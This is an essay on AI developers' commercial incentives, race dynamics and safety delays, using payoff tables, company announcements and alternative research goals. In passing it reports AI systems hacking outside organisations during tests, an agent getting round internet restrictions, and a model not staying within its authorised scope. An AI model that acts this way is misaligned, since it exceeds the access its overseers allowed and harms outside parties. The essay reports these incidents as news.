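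By 10 November Anthropic was treating the threshold as already met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The site interprets this as a reassessment of the risk and not necessarily a discovery, which is possible because the threshold depends partly on expectations. Anthropic's policy now requires it to consider much stronger security and closer monitoring of its models' behavior. Anthropic gave investors a share price range in the same amendment, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

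Anthropic gave investors grounds to read the change as either a warning or an advertisement. It told them that AI research by AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Models might also pass flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. In their letter to investors, the founders accept that safety may require this, particularly when AI itself is driving the progress, Playtech.ro reports.

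This is strong evidence that automated research is part of how Anthropic intends to make money, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic got the idea because it wanted to make money. Automating research involves almost the same work whether the goal is to earn revenue or to surpass human cognition.

### Would coding have come first anyway?

Developers could justify their focus on code and agents without citing customer demand. Programs are easy to check, and researchers write code regularly, so they notice a coding model's mistakes and are the first to benefit when it improves. Models' ability to code also appeared partly by accident. OpenAI found that GPT-3 could write simple programs without being specifically trained to, and it built Codex in 2021 to develop that ability.

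People with little to sell also chose to work on code. Academics, mainly at Princeton, created SWE-bench, for years the standard test of whether a model can fix real software. DeepSeek, which could rely on money from a hedge fund, released a coding model as its first product in November 2023 and gave it away. These cases make it likely that developers would have worked on code even if programmers were badly paid, but they don't show that developers would have spent as much on it.

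Both explanations predict heavy investment in software, so software can't tell them apart. Other kinds of work can.

| | Buyers pay a lot | Buyers pay little |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to score** | Software, chip design | Contest mathematics, go |
| **Hard to score** | Company valuations, legal advice | Literary criticism, local history |

Developers who chose their research on scientific grounds would invest in the whole top row, with no special interest in company valuations, while developers who chose it for revenue would invest in the whole left-hand column. OpenAI's work with bankers is evidence for the commercial explanation. DeepMind's years of work on Go and several developers' work on contest mathematics fit the scientific one better, though a famous mathematical result is also good publicity.

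The companies that supply training tasks could improve on this table because they know how many tasks each developer has bought for each occupation. If two occupations are equally hard to score but one has ten times the total wages, and developers buy far more tasks for that one, money is a likely reason.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so OpenAI would pay more attention to occupations with large payrolls even if it cared only about its mission. That test would therefore work better for Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose definitions don't depend on what work is worth.

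A period when revenue changed and wages didn't would be a more useful test for OpenAI. The total pay of the world's programmers hardly moved between early 2025 and late 2026, while Anthropic's revenue from coding agents rose enormously. If OpenAI moved computing power and researchers to coding only after it saw those sales, the Charter can't explain the timing. OpenAI's closure of Sora and its turn towards developers and businesses fit that pattern, but coding agents also became much more capable in the same period, which would have attracted scientists as well. Separating the two explanations would require OpenAI's records of the projects it considered, including the computing power requested for each, the revenue managers expected from it, and their reasons for rejecting some projects.

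## Can a developer afford a different goal?

Developers often say that they have little choice, because a rival would overtake anyone who slowed down or aimed lower. Whether they are right depends on how much a developer loses by holding back while others go ahead. Even complete records of the projects that OpenAI turned down wouldn't show what would have happened to the company if it had chosen them.

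### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a powerful model nearly ready. Each can release it now or spend six more months making it safer. The table shows their profits for the year in billions of dollars, with A's first. The figures are invented.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A releases now** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

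If B waits, A earns 14 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 7 by releasing and 4 by waiting. A therefore earns more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited.

Now suppose that buyers, insurers or regulators make an early release cost its developer $5 billion on average.

| | B waits | B releases now |
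|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **A releases now** | 9, 4 | 2, 2 |

Waiting is now the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. For this to hold with these numbers, the average cost of an early release has to exceed $4 billion, or more than $40 billion per failure if only one early release in ten goes wrong. At an average cost of $3.5 billion, each developer would wait if its rival released but release if its rival waited, so probably one would release and the other would wait. If only A faced the $5 billion cost, A would wait, B would release, and B would take most of the market.

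Buyers have imposed little of this cost so far. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). That quarter, OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly half and Anthropic's by 45%. The systems did this during tests, so customers may have felt it didn't concern them.

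The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from company policies, which would leave the loss with the developer or its customer. Fines are small compared with the profits at stake. California's 2025 law on frontier models caps them at $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, or about $1 billion for Anthropic. A regulator with the power to block a release could have more effect than either fine, because a developer that can't release its model gains nothing by finishing it first.

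Real AI races involve more than two developers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race among several teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. They found that the danger grew with the number of teams and with how much the teams knew about one another's progress. Public test scores, which help customers compare AI models, might therefore make the race more dangerous.

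In both tables, the developers build the system either way and choose only when to release it. Replacing "waits" with "builds something narrower" turns this into a choice of goals. The most important figure is then the 4 that a developer earns if its rival goes ahead without it. If a narrower business could earn 8 instead, A would do better to leave the race than to compete with B, but B would carry on. A single developer can therefore be free to choose another goal even when its choice would not stop the industry from pursuing the old one.

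### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has removed the pressure to sell products. Its founders said in 2024 that their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Investors valued the company at $5 billion that September and $32 billion the following April, when it had no product.

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by late 2025, enough to pay for eight weeks of OpenAI's research and development at that year's rate. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever argued that the gap between his company and larger developers was smaller than it looked, because they use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to research, which counts against his claim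 about serving customers.

Sutskever's company kept the superhuman goal without any customers, which is good evidence that the goal doesn't depend on daily pressure to sell. It is weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, since the investors presumably expect superintelligence to be worth a great deal. The company also faced competition. In 2025 Meta tried to buy it, failed, and hired one of its three founders, Daniel Gross. Sutskever also told Patel that he might drop the plan to go straight to superintelligence if it took too long, partly because he saw value in letting people see powerful AI at work.

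### What holding back has cost

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It had decided that it could not accept the outcome marked 4 in the first table.

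In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The software engineer who writes Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the industry, dismissed Anthropic's June pledge, saying it applied only if every rival slowed down too.

Yet Anthropic has held back alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, while it was withholding Mythos, and by 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. The delay may therefore have slowed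 growth later, although he also mentions unpopular releases and data retention issues with one model, Fable.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Many headlines wrongly said it had postponed a model's release. Its prospectus had already disclosed an earlier delay of more than a month, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* says was meant to protect the model and other intellectual property from theft. A company with no interest in humanity's future would also want to protect its most valuable property. The November announcement added a second purpose, improving the model's alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people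 from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The new transfers are about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but a larger share of its researchers.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of what the delay will cost, but its dependence on new models gives some idea. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. If revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 45% a quarter, and the delay eventually pushes all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay. That is roughly $4 billion in a quarter the size of the next one. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public. Permanently losing customers to rivals would be more serious.

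Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market's opening and finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not seem worried by the delay, though Tech Trenches points out that some funds had to buy the shares regardless of what they thought of it, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day.

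Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. That is a fair complaint about the announcement, but Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with much the same access as employees, who could in principle check both dates. The blog's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) said the company was considering a release that September to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic released products that bring in money now while delaying one that would have brought in money later.

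OpenAI has also stopped work on models several times. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions. That month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

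OpenAI hasn't said what any of this cost, and outsiders can't work it out from one quarter's revenue. It still released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, a cheap model for clerical work, so shelving the strongest model in a range didn't stop it from selling others. The effect on its share listing is also unclear. The Los Angeles Times linked Sam Altman's reluctance to list this year to safety risks, while Yeni Şafak said OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

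### Letters, accords and a call for prohibition

Developers and their critics have proposed several ways to slow everyone at once.

| Document | What it asks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | Nobody |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, open letter, 2026 | A slower, balanced pace of development | Nobody |
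| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among democracies, then coordination with other governments | Anthropic, by its own promise, for the evaluators only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies that signed, but no court can enforce it |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | A law with five elements, including limits on AI that builds AI | Anthropic, by its own promise, for a short version of one limit |

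Only the Statement on Superintelligence asks developers to give up the goal, at least for now. The other four documents would let developers keep pursuing the same systems, but with more care. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, but no chief executive of a leading developer.

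Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, links to the open letter and explains pacing as building AI at a balanced rate, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also writes that developers can slow down together without sacrificing commercial advantage. In the first table, that is the move from 7 each to 10 each. But rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

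The White House accord provides little of that support. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police", and Trump called it "morally binding".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the law would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety and security research. The company decides which research qualifies, and some work, such as teaching a model to find flaws in code, could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities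 research.

Amodei also argues that a leading developer can change its rivals' incentives without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. If he is right, companies that lose scarce engineers over safety face a small version of the penalty in the second table. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that this can work but thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence.

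### Other goals and who would pay for them

A developer that wanted to leave the race would need something else to build. Two Meta researchers proposed one alternative in December 2025, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025). They sort self-improving AI by what a system can change about itself: its weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data, its objective, its architecture or its code. Ordinary training changes only the weights, while full recursive self-improvement would change all five with no human involved.

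Weston and Foerster would instead train models to be good research partners. Developers would write tests for skills such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and working out why it failed, and then train models to do better on them, as they already do for coding. A test might give a researcher and a model a failed experiment and measure how quickly they find the fault together. Weston and Foerster claim that this would be both safer and faster than removing people from the research, but they offer arguments and no experiments. They also expect co-improvement to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself, so it is a different route to much the same goal.

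Meta paid for this work with money from its other businesses. The first users of such a research partner would probably be developers' own staff. They have good reason to want one while agents still need help with research. But if human researchers become the slowest part of the process, a developer will be tempted to drop them, for the same reason that a buyer in the earlier example wanted to stop paying $8 for a human check.

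Tests that score people and AI together could change the goal more directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the quality of a team's results, what happens to the person (whether they learn, stay in control and rely on the model only when they should), and how well the two communicate. The most important comparison is between the team and whichever member does better alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 tumours in 100 and a model finds 88. Together they might find 92, more than either finds alone. If they find only 85, that is better than the radiologist working alone, but the hospital would find more tumours by using just the model.

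Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. In another study, using a model as a sounding board helped non-experts produce work nearly as good as experts', but letting it write the first draft made experts' work worse because they stuck too closely to that draft. Both results suggest that a developer could gain a good deal by training models for teamwork, but the developer would first need a quick way to measure teamwork. Psychologists measure trust and mental effort with surveys and trained observers, which would be far too slow for a public leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

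There is already a large market for AI that helps employees work better, but not yet for tests of how well employees and AI perform as a team. PayPal and the International Rescue Committee, which count the hours that Claude saves their employees, are paying for that team performance and could reasonably ask developers for better evidence of it. Until enough customers do, universities and research funders will probably pay for most of these tests.

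Narrow scientific systems have a market too, but a much smaller one. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "domain-specific" superintelligence for systems of this kind, including chess programs. DeepMind gives AlphaFold's predictions away, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses related models to design drugs. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million upfront, which Anthropic now takes in in about half a day, and up to nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeded.

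A developer could support itself on such contracts, but not at Anthropic's present size. General models also compete for the same customers. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, already uses Claude to answer research questions. But a general model can run a narrow one as a tool, so a drug company might pay for both.

Brain-computer interfaces come closest to extending a person's own mind. Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which changes what a person can do, from a tool like a calculator, which gives the right answer without making its owner better at arithmetic. An interface records electrical or other signals from the brain, and software, often AI, interprets them. Electrodes inside the skull give sharper readings than a headset but require surgery, which can cause bleeding, infection or brain damage. Most research aims to help people with paralysis control a computer, a wheelchair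 or an artificial limb by thought. Devices that could also stimulate the brain were still experimental when Erler and Müller wrote.

There is little evidence that such devices make healthy people cleverer. The company BrainCo sold schools a headband meant to measure pupils' attention, and some Chinese schools tried it, but researchers have questioned how reliably such headsets measure brain activity. Musk's company Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 but had put its implant in only about twenty people by early 2026, all in trials. Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which OpenAI helped finance and which raised about $250 million in January 2026. Investors and research funders pay for nearly all of this work, and health insurers may eventually pay for treatment, but a healthy office worker who wants to think faster can subscribe to a chatbot without having surgery.

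Musk, too, is developing implants because he thinks AI will otherwise leave people behind, and he is also trying to build superhuman AI.

### How much room developers have

The market provides strong evidence for the view that only rules for every developer can change the goal. Free, downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. A developer that stopped improving its models for longer than that would have to compete with free models about as good as its own. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. The two estimates are unlikely to both be right, because Chinese companies make most of the best free models, but even a year is short. If Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies would still be in it, so the industry's goal would stay the same. On this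 view, even the best-intentioned developer can do little more than ask for a law, and an American law would not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Anthropic's experience offers some support for the view that developers have more freedom than they claim. It held back its best model in a quarter when revenue more than doubled, and its shares rose on the day it announced the longer delay. Its founders have the votes and the cash to do it again. Google, Meta and Microsoft have other businesses that could support a less ambitious AI programme for decades. Customers also consider more than price. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, free models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, but Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. This suggests a developer can charge for quality that has little to do with surpassing every human expert, though much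 of Anthropic's quality may come from trying to surpass them.

The market evidence supports both sides because they are often talking about different choices. Developers have shown that they can afford to delay a model for weeks or months, so their claims to have no choice at all deserve some scepticism. No leading developer has yet tested whether it can afford a less ambitious goal. Microsoft comes closest, since it says it is willing to give up some capability for control and its other businesses can fund the attempt.

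Anthropic says it will extend its delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If OpenAI or Google has released a better model by then, extending it will cost Anthropic more than the first six weeks did.
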